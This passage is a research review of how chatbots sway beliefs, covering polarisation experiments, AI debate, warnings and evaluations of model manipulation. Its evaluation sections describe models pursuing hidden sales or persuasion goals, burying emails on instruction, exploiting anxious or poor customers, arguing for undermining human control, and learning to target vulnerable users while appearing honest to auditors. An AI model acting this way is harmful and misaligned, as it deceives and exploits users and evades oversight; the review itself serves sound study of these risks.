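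The wording of a chatbot's answer affects how far people follow it. Wu and colleagues had 304 people judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response, and varied how detailed and confident the response was. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident answers also changed people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. A chatbot that says "I believe" and cites a source may therefore be more persuasive than one that insists, which is acceptable if the citation is real.

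People may also ignore a correct answer. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), US adults checked climate claims with ChatGPT. Their ratings of how credible the claims and answers were depended mainly on their own backgrounds and views. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus, and those familiar with ChatGPT, gave higher ratings. The people who most need a correction may therefore be the least likely to trust it, although the conspiracy experiments suggest that a longer exchange about their own reasons can still change their minds.

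Some early evidence suggests that regular help from a chatbot also weakens people's own judgement. In a month-long trial with 67 people, accuracy at judging news rose by 21% while the chatbot was helping. By the fourth week, accuracy without its help had fallen by about 15%, mainly because people had become worse at spotting fake items.

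## Experiments with designs meant to widen views or protect users

Most of the harms in the experiments so far depended on how someone had set up the chatbot, for example by instructing it to agree with the user or to argue for one side. Researchers have also tried set-ups that might help, including chatbots that play an unexpected political role, systems with several voices, assistants that help people talk to each other, and warnings that put users on their guard. Many of these trials measured hostility between political parties, which can fall without people meeting any new views.

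### A partisan who breaks expectations

Americans usually expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when a conversation defies these expectations. They asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue, write down their position and discuss it with a GPT-4.1 chatbot for up to four exchanges. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

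The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Before the conversation, the gap averaged 47.5 points on a 100-point scale. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which agreed with the participant and spoke as a member of their party. The last two columns use five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with that group again |
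|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | 5.3 points smaller | 0.28 lower | 0.63 lower |
| Own party, disagrees | 3.1 points smaller | 0.80 lower | 0.23 lower |
| Other party, disagrees | 3.0 points smaller | 0.71 lower | 0.82 lower |

The result for the disagreeing opponent disappeared when the researchers included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. The dissenter from the participant's own party narrowed the gap mainly by making people cooler towards their own side, which not everyone would consider an improvement. People's positions on the issues didn't become detectably more moderate or extreme. At least four weeks later, almost all the effects had gone.

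The experiment had no control group that skipped the conversation. Talking to an agreeable chatbot from their own party may have made people in the comparison group more hostile, which would account for part of the 5.3-point difference.

The most successful chatbot played a fictional supporter of the other party who agreed with the participant, so it didn't expose them to an opposing position. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that people overestimate how extreme the other party is, so the conversation may have corrected a mistake. But they measured only how much people's view of the other party changed, not whether it became more accurate. If almost no Republicans share a Democrat's view on an issue, a chatbot playing one who does could mislead the Democrat.

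### Debate, discussion and devil's advocacy

In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot that tried to win a debate with one that looked for common ground. Of their 527 US participants, 469 talked to a chatbot running GPT-5.1 and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some chatbot users defended their own view while the chatbot opposed it, and others argued against their own view while the chatbot defended it.

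The search for common ground reduced hostility more than debate did, by 0.26 SD, but only among the devil's advocates. When people defended their own view, the chatbot's style made no significant difference, contrary to what the researchers expected.

Which side people argued mattered more. Those who defended their own view became less hostile to people on the other side than those who played devil's advocate did, by 0.21 SD. Research on classroom debates had suggested the opposite. Playing devil's advocate probably worked less well here because people had to invent arguments they didn't believe while a fluent chatbot made the case for what they already thought. Consistent with this, devil's advocates who faced the chatbot reported understanding the other side less well than those who wrote the essay, by 0.53 SD.

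People who defended their own view against opposing arguments moved 0.43 SD further towards the other side than people who defended theirs in an essay. Their hostility also fell by 0.33 SD more, but this difference just missed statistical significance, and the essay groups were too small for precise estimates. When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new topic, their hostility had risen again.

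Chatbots that disagree with users may not suit everyone. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. In the transcripts, moderates seemed the most open to persuasion, while people with more extreme views sometimes held firmly to their views when the chatbot disagreed. This pattern comes from reading the conversations, so it needs to be tested in an experiment designed for the purpose.

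### Several voices instead of one

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) argue that a single confident answer discourages people from thinking further. They propose showing several personas side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, and leaving the user to weigh what each one says. They haven't tested the idea on users. According to their review, researchers have mostly evaluated such systems with automated measures or expert ratings, and there is little evidence about how people use them over time.

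Researchers have tested a simpler arrangement, in which two chatbots debate and a person decides which is right. The format began as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds and took questions. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for a randomly chosen side.

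Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. The difference was clearest among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by about 7 points after debates and fell by about 7 points after sessions with the adviser. Among sceptics, debates also did better than the adviser, but the difference was not statistically significant.

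*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on little-known scientific subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In five experiments with 507 people, each person judged only one claim. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was far from statistically significant.

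*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions towards the agents' position more than a single agent did. People also reported more social pressure from a group, especially when the agents disagreed with them. Five personas with different names but the same opinion could therefore put peer pressure on a user while seeming to offer a variety of views.

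Outside politics, *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025) compared one agent with several as discussion partners for people reading research papers. Both helped readers come up with more distinct viewpoints, so some of the benefit may come from simply discussing the paper. Readers with several agents spent much of their effort analysing the agents' answers, while a single agent seemed better for consolidating the paper's content. A trial of the full proposal would give people either a set of varied personas or one ordinary chatbot to discuss a political question with, and then have them explain each side.

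### Helping people talk to each other

An AI system can also help people discuss their disagreements with each other. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment with 1,574 participants, which paired people who disagreed about US gun laws for online chats. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, now a very old model, for rephrasing a message before sending it. The suggestions restated the partner's point, acknowledged the partner's right to a different view, or made the message more polite. People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions.

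The other person in the chat benefited most. If their partner had received at least one suggestion, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did. They were also 2.5 points more willing to respect political opponents in general. This rose to about 6 points in chats that lasted long enough for four suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in chats that long. Assisted chats didn't change views on gun policy more than ordinary chats did, and the researchers found no lasting effects nearly three months later.

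The suggestions changed the tone of messages but not their topics, so participants still read a real opponent's arguments. A chatbot playing an opponent might not make the arguments a real one would. One drawback is that people may credit their opponent for polite wording that GPT-3 wrote, though the opponent did choose to send it.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", which mediates for a whole group. Members write their opinions, and a language model drafts a statement that the group might endorse. Members then criticise the draft, and the model revises it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and members' views often moved closer together. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of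 the UK public gave similar results.

The successful statements included dissenting opinions as well as the majority's, so members could see views they didn't share. But if everyone then agrees on the same statement, the group has fewer opinions than before.

Other systems help people contribute. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents organised a brainstorming session around a structured map of the discussion. Participants came up with more ideas each and were less hesitant to speak up than in sessions without AI.

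Talking to other people may narrow partisan divides more than talking to a chatbot does. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with six language models to deliberative polls, in which members of the public study an issue and discuss it with each other. The polls narrowed the gap between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans, but there was no evidence that the chatbots did. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. A deliberative poll also takes far more time than a chat, which may explain part of the difference.

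### Warnings and lessons

Unlike the designs above, a warning is meant to change how people listen to a chatbot without changing the chatbot itself. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a few sentences warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with a chatbot that tried to change their minds.

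People who read the warning changed their attitudes 48% less than people who didn't (plausible range 37% to 60%), a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. General trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant.

The 48% figure may understate how much the warning protected people. People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, even if nothing has persuaded them. Because the chatbot argued against anyone with a clear opinion, this shift would look like persuasion. Suppose attitudes move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, but 2 points of each change would have happened anyway. The warning would then have cut real persuasion from 6 points to 2, a reduction of two thirds rather than half.

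Other warnings have had much less effect. Telling people that Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing assistant was biased didn't reduce its influence, and people who knew that a chatbot would challenge their conspiracy theory still changed their minds about as much as those who didn't know. Perhaps a warning helps people resist only when they notice that someone is arguing with them, and they may not notice this when an assistant suggests a sentence. Suspicion may also weaken the effect of strong evidence less than that of a one-sided political case. Nobody has tested these explanations side by side.

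*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a longer lesson, in which participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. This improved their knowledge of AI and made them less likely to be persuaded by it. But people who knew more about AI, or trusted it less, were no harder to persuade, so it isn't clear why the exercise worked.

### Warnings that block accurate information

A warning could also make people resist a chatbot's correct claims. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to change their minds in three rounds of conversation.

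Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. The strongest version added true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but showed each party a selection that made ChatGPT look hostile to it. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw a picture of him with Trump.

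Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who completely abandoned the mistaken view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. People who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that it led them to treat a conversation about economics as a contest between parties.

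This warning therefore made people less likely to accept corrections. The result fits Zaller's model, because the warning in effect gave the chatbot a party label. Politicians can easily give the same warning by telling their supporters that a chatbot favors the other side.

A fourth group read a general notice that AI systems may show bias despite their designers' efforts, and the notice had no detectable effect. Orchinik and Rand's warning may have put people on guard because it suggested bad intent. It said that a chatbot might be trying to manipulate the reader, while the general notice described unintended bias. Orchinik and Rand used political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their experiments can't show whether their warning would also make people resist an accurate correction. Neither study has shown that a warning can make people harder to mislead without making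 them harder to inform.

### Reordering a social media feed

A language model can also affect which views people meet by reordering their social media feeds. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to the model, which scored political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

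After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts far down some people's feeds and adding extra ones to other people's feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The researchers say each change is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in US party hostility. The increase in warmth could be very small, as its plausible range is 0.2 to 4.1 points.

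People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no detectable difference.

The experiment shows that removing content can improve how people feel about opponents, but it didn't measure the range of views they saw. A hostile post may contain a position or news that the reader wouldn't see elsewhere. If calmer posts from the same side replace it, the reader could become friendlier toward opponents while seeing fewer arguments.

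### Whether people would use these designs

People might avoid a tool that challenges them. As the table above shows, people were less satisfied with every alternative to the agreeable member of their own party, and less willing to have another such discussion. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) also found that people trusted an opposing chatbot less and thought it communicated worse. Many people prefer agreeable chatbots, so a company whose product argues with users could lose them to a competitor.

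Few of these trials can show how serious the problem is, because they paid people to take part. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues offered $24 an hour, and about a third of their participants still didn't return for the second session. The people who sign up may also need the help least. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Hartland and colleagues (2025) gave a voting-advice chatbot to 331 Germans before the 2024 European election. 88% had already used Germany's main voting-advice website, compared with an estimated 37% of voters. Participants found the chatbot informative, and some said it made them reflect on their views, though there was no comparison group.

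Designs that don't confront people seem to put them off much less. Reordering feeds had no significant effect on time spent on X or on how often people liked and shared posts. The chatbot from the other party that agreed with people lowered satisfaction by only 0.28 points. But these designs also show people little or no extra disagreement, so more comfortable designs may widen exposure less. Broader search answers are an encouraging exception, since people rated them just as useful as narrow ones.

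### Whether moderating people is itself an influence

Someone has to decide that less hostility or more moderate opinions would be good before building a system to produce them. In the feed experiment, 74% of participants reported no impact on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, but a company that did this to its users without telling them would come close to manipulation in the sense of hidden influence. The list of hostile features is also open to dispute, because a person can have good reasons to oppose a bipartisan deal.

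Some influence is unavoidable, as defenders of these designs can argue, because every feed has some order and platforms already choose one to keep people engaged. That doesn't show that any particular kind of influence is acceptable. Defenders can also argue that several of these designs changed how people felt about opponents without changing their positions on policy. This makes those designs less intrusive than a persuasive chatbot, although feelings about a party can affect how someone votes. The argument doesn't apply to Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues' chatbot, because people who defended their own view against it did change their opinions.

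*DeliberationBench* offers a standard for judging such changes. A chatbot's influence is easier to defend if it moves people in roughly the direction they would move after studying the issue and discussing it with fellow citizens. This is a better standard than a company's own opinions. But it compares only where people end up, so it would not detect a chatbot that brought them to the same conclusion with invented statistics.

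Giving people control answers more of the objection. The assistant in the gun-law chats showed each suggestion to the sender, who could edit or ignore it, and senders rejected about a third. A feed could offer the same choice through a visible setting.

### When balance misleads

A debate gives a false claim as much space as a true one, so it can leave people less accurate than a single adviser that argues for the truth. In the data from Rahman and colleagues, people's final judgements were right about 84% of the time when the single adviser happened to argue for the truth, and about 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. With debate, they were right 70% of the time.

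If *p* is the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the truth, and people respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be

84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) per cent.

This passes 70% when *p* is about 0.7. The experiment's adviser was right only half the time, which made debate look better than it would against an accurate chatbot. On a settled question, such as whether vaccines cause autism, a chatbot that is right much more than 70% of the time should help people more by answering plainly than by staging a debate. Debate is more useful when people can't tell how reliable the adviser is, or when its operator may have an interest in one side.

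A debate between AI models can be uneven even on questions of value, which may have no correct answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions before having them debate, and found that they were more persuasive when defending the side they agreed with. Two copies of the same model could therefore give equal space to both sides of the minimum wage debate and still make a more persuasive case for the side the model already favoured.

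## Tests of whether models manipulate people

Evaluators score the process (a model's propensity to manipulate) separately from the outcome (its efficacy), because a change in someone's opinion doesn't by itself show manipulation. A chatbot could turn someone against a $15 minimum wage by describing a good study of small shops or by frightening them with an invented wave of closures, and their opinion could change by the same amount either way. An attempt to frighten someone can also fail, but it still counts because it disregards the person's ability to reason and the same words might work on someone else.

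### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both process and outcome for Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model. They ran experiments on public policy, finance and health in the UK (3,590 people), the US (3,749) and India (2,762). Participants rated their initial view from 0 to 100, for example on whether police should use live facial recognition in public. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

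- One group talked to a model with a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- Another talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- The control group read cards whose arguments favoured one side.

To measure propensity, the researchers counted the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, which they had chosen with outside experts:

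- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent dangers
- maligning or scapegoating another group
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the news media
- making people doubt their own memory or judgement
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

A second language model did the counting, and only for the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that subject.

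The researchers measured efficacy by changes in belief and two kinds of action. People who initially disagreed counted as persuaded if they crossed the scale's midpoint of 50. Those who started at 50 or already agreed had to move at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The actions seemed to have real consequences. In the US policy experiment, people could sign a petition and give some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In the finance experiment, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a $1 bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In the health experiment, they could ask for advice about a food supplement and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

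| | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: switched sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: switched sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Policy: gave money | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios. In finance, 327 people switched sides after talking to the manipulative model and 175 didn't, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. This can make the difference seem larger than the percentages do, since 65% of people switched with the model and 35% with the cards.

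Of the three choices about money, only the one in finance differed significantly between the groups. The model did worst in health, where people found it repetitive and less helpful. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews, so some of the difference between topics comes from the cards.

Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to take action on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons combined people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards, so the differences may reflect that Indian participants were more willing to sign and donate in general, rather than that the model affected them more.

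### More manipulative cues, similar results

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative cue when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Participants rated them almost equally helpful, at 4.24 and 4.25 out of 5, but found the more manipulative one slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

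The other subjects complicate this result. Telling the model to manipulate made it better at strengthening people's preferences in finance and at getting people to switch sides in health. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues were responsible. The ban on invented information may also have made the other version more accurate.

People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on people and institutions. A model may appeal to guilt only when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt makes people harder to persuade.

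### Rankings that change with the task

A model that manipulates in one setting may not do so in another. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models in 13,590 runs of six tasks:

- bargaining over a shared resource
- arguing the false side of a debate
- contributing to a common fund
- selling products, some with known defects
- rating job candidates while secretly favouring one of them
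- sorting a user's email under a hidden instruction to bury certain subjects, such as billing complaints

They varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, as well as the reward and how much manipulation would help.

The models' rankings in the first five tasks had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With only six models, this is weak evidence that they have no general tendency to manipulate. A correlation between two rankings would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, and none of the correlations did.

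The tasks also measured different things. The sales task counted misleading answers to a buyer's questions, which is clearly relevant to manipulation. The common-fund task measured how little a model contributed, and the committee task measured the model's private rating of its favourite before any discussion. Neither is an attempt to influence anyone, so models might rank differently across the tasks even if manipulation were a stable trait.

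The evidence that instructions matter is stronger. In the common-fund task, Grok 4 withheld nothing when its instructions forbade manipulation and 96% of its tokens when they permitted it. In the email task, Llama 3.3 buried messages on the targeted subject 72 percentage points more often than other messages when it had permission, and still about 20 points more often when told never to let the subject affect its decisions. Claude Opus 4.7 buried almost none under any instructions.

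When models had to misrepresent facts, as in the sales task, the difficulty of the task mattered more than the instructions. A seller with a good product has little reason to mislead. In the email task, instructions mattered more than difficulty, as Zaman and colleagues had predicted before running it.

In the email task, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 responded to the stated reward about as much as they did to permission. The paper's conclusion that merely mentioning a reward in a prompt has no effect is therefore too strong.

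### Willingness to argue for harmful claims

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which Costello and colleagues used in their conspiracy experiments, measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, wrote 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, arguments for undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence. One model plays a user who rejects the statement, and the model under test is prompted to change the user's mind over three rounds. A third model labels whether each reply attempts to persuade, and a separate check identifies refusals.

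The 2025 tests found a gap in safety training. GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful statements, but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. FAR.AI, the research organisation that ran the tests, disclosed the results to developers. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini then made far fewer attempts to argue for harmful statements.

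That progress didn't last for all of them. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the plainly harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on about 90% at its low reasoning setting and about 25% at its high one. More reasoning made no difference to the other two models. All three models now have successors.

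Models that rarely argue for violence may still often argue for conspiracy theories. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. In a later study by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 complied in almost all conversations. In a five-week course project, Begmuratov found that four models that anyone can download argued for conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time.

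The test measures whether a model obeys a harmful request more than whether it manipulates people, because the model is told to persuade and even an honest argument counts as an attempt. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapted the test to see whether a model persuades without being told which side to take. But that study used one small model and counted only arguments for the claim, so it would miss a model that argued just as hard against the claim.

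### Manipulative patterns in ordinary replies

Models can also manipulate users without any instruction to win them over. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, looked for the chatbot equivalent of "dark patterns", a term for designs that steer people against their own intentions, such as a website that hides the button for cancelling a subscription. They wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke six patterns:

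- favouring the developer's own products
- encouraging a sense of friendship to keep the user
- sycophancy
- presenting the chatbot as a person
- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it

Fourteen models, all now very old, showed the pattern that the prompt was designed to provoke in 48% of their answers on average. The rate was 79% for sneaking, 77% for encouraging friendship and 13% for sycophancy. Because the prompts were designed to provoke these patterns, the figures don't measure how often they occur in everyday use. The categories are also debatable, because a chatbot that writes a scam message at a user's request does something harmful but isn't manipulating that user.

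*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English and nearly 40 models from 2025 or earlier. The average rate was about 28% in Chinese and 29% in English. This doesn't show that models improved, because the prompts and categories changed. The rate for encouraging friendship was still high, at 72% in Chinese and 75% in English.

Claude Opus 4 had the lowest scores. Liu and colleagues report an English average of 11.7% for it with reasoning switched on, but its eight category scores average 16.8%, which is still the lowest. They excluded prompts that a model refused because of its safety policy, which makes cautious models look worse. If a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts and shows a dark pattern in 10 of the others, its score is 20%, rather than the 10% it would be if refusals were counted.

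### Training on users' approval

Training models on users' approval can lead them to manipulate people as well as flatter them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Williams and colleagues that models trained on user feedback learned to target the users most open to manipulation.

A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose everyone gives an honest answer an approval score of 0.8. An answer that encourages a bad decision scores 1.0 with 2 users in 100, who badly want to hear it, and 0.2 with the rest. The average approval is then:

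- 0.8 if everyone gets the honest answer
- 0.216 if everyone gets the harmful one
- (0.98 × 0.8) + (0.02 × 1.0) = 0.804 if only the two vulnerable users get the harmful one

Training that rewards only approval favours the third option if the model can tell the two users apart. The gain in approval is tiny, but the reward doesn't penalise the option. An auditor who talked to the model as an ordinary user would see only honest answers.

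Similar problems can arise in real products. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after it began excessively validating users' harmful or delusional statements. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. However, the update affected many users, which made the problem easier to spot than the targeting that Williams and colleagues described.

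### Commercial motives

A business can tell its chatbot what to sell. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an airline customer who is short of money and must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When it was given a hidden goal of promoting the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

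One study tested 15 models on 540 choices, each time giving the model the goal of promoting the option it didn't normally recommend. Nine open models pushed that option in 13.9% of replies without the goal and 54.1% with it. Gemini models followed the goal in 87% to 91% of replies, but GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1%, whatever its instructions.

To see whether the models exploited weakness, the researchers compared customers who said they were anxious or short of money with those who said the opposite. In the nine open models, the sales goal increased exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they were well informed. The customers were scripted, so these figures measure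 only the models' propensity to exploit weakness.

The open models pushed the goal 69.3% of the time, up from 54.1%, when the prompt offered a reward of 100 points and told them to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. This seems to conflict with Zaman and colleagues' finding that stated rewards have no effect, but the instruction about the customer may have caused the increase.

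In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe, fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products. Labelling the products "Sponsored" didn't significantly reduce the effect of the steering.

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. If the company behind one earns more when people stay longer, it has a reason to discourage them from leaving. When a user says "good night", the chatbot might try to make them feel guilty by asking why they always abandon it, or it might hint at a secret it was about to share.

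DarkBench's friendship category comes close to testing whether a chatbot resists a user's goodbye, but doesn't measure it. Warmth isn't manipulative in itself, and Kran and colleagues cite evidence that humanlike chatbots can reduce loneliness. A better test would have users say they want to stop, then record whether the chatbot accepts this or pressures them to stay.

### Graders, simulated users and short conversations

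Most of these tests use one model to grade another. Akbulut and colleagues' grader was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly difficult ones. People aren't a reliable standard either. On a small sample of the difficult cases, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the grader and −0.05 with laypeople, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Graders can also be biased towards models from the same family. A Gemini model, for example, judged Gemini's bias towards its own brand more leniently than other graders did. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling exploitation from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would give 50%. Trained detectors reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

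Researchers can use simulated users to test models on topics too dangerous to try on people, but simulated users can't show whether a real person would give in, and they can change how the model behaves. When Gemini 3 Pro was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies to real users contained manipulative cues, compared with 64.5% of its replies to simulated users. Without those instructions, the shares were 8.8% and 22.3%.

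User reports are an unreliable way to detect manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns, and 80% of them never flagged a manipulative reply. Immediate warnings reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering from 71.7% to 53.7%, but didn't lead them to flag more replies. That estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 30 people, but it suggests that people can resist manipulation without identifying it.

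Nearly all the tests are short. DarkBench scores a single reply, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation normally lasts three rounds, and DeepMind's participants had one conversation each. A companion chatbot that makes someone dependent on it over several months could pass all of them.

### What the law and developers count as manipulation

A chatbot can score high on these tests without breaking the law. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

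The airline chatbot might count as exploiting a customer's economic situation, but a regulator would still have to show that losing $270 was a significant harm. Experiments can't settle this directly because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on participants, so Akbulut and colleagues use small losses as a proxy. They note that many small harms could add up to a large one for society.

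The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, covers models that could strategically distort beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It could apply to a chatbot that misled voters across a country, but probably not to one that overcharged a single customer.

Developers also set their own thresholds. The 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework has one for models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. This threshold depends on how effectively a model manipulates people, so a model can manipulate often without reaching it.

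Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and they think the model probably was more effective. They add that the study was too small to establish whether the increase was real. The margins of error were wide enough to allow for no increase, but a study that imprecise is also poor evidence that a model is safe.

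## Field experiments

In most experiments on chatbots, researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. In a field experiment, they change a product for a random share of its users and record how those people use it for their own purposes. Of two large field experiments, the Washington Post experiment with AI answers covers the range of views people meet, and the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion covers manipulation.

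### AI answers at The Washington Post

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, The Washington Post tested a search feature it was about to launch as Ask The Post AI. The first time a reader searched the site, software assigned their browser to one of two groups. In one, 26,639 readers got the usual list of articles. In the other, 10,922 readers got the list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

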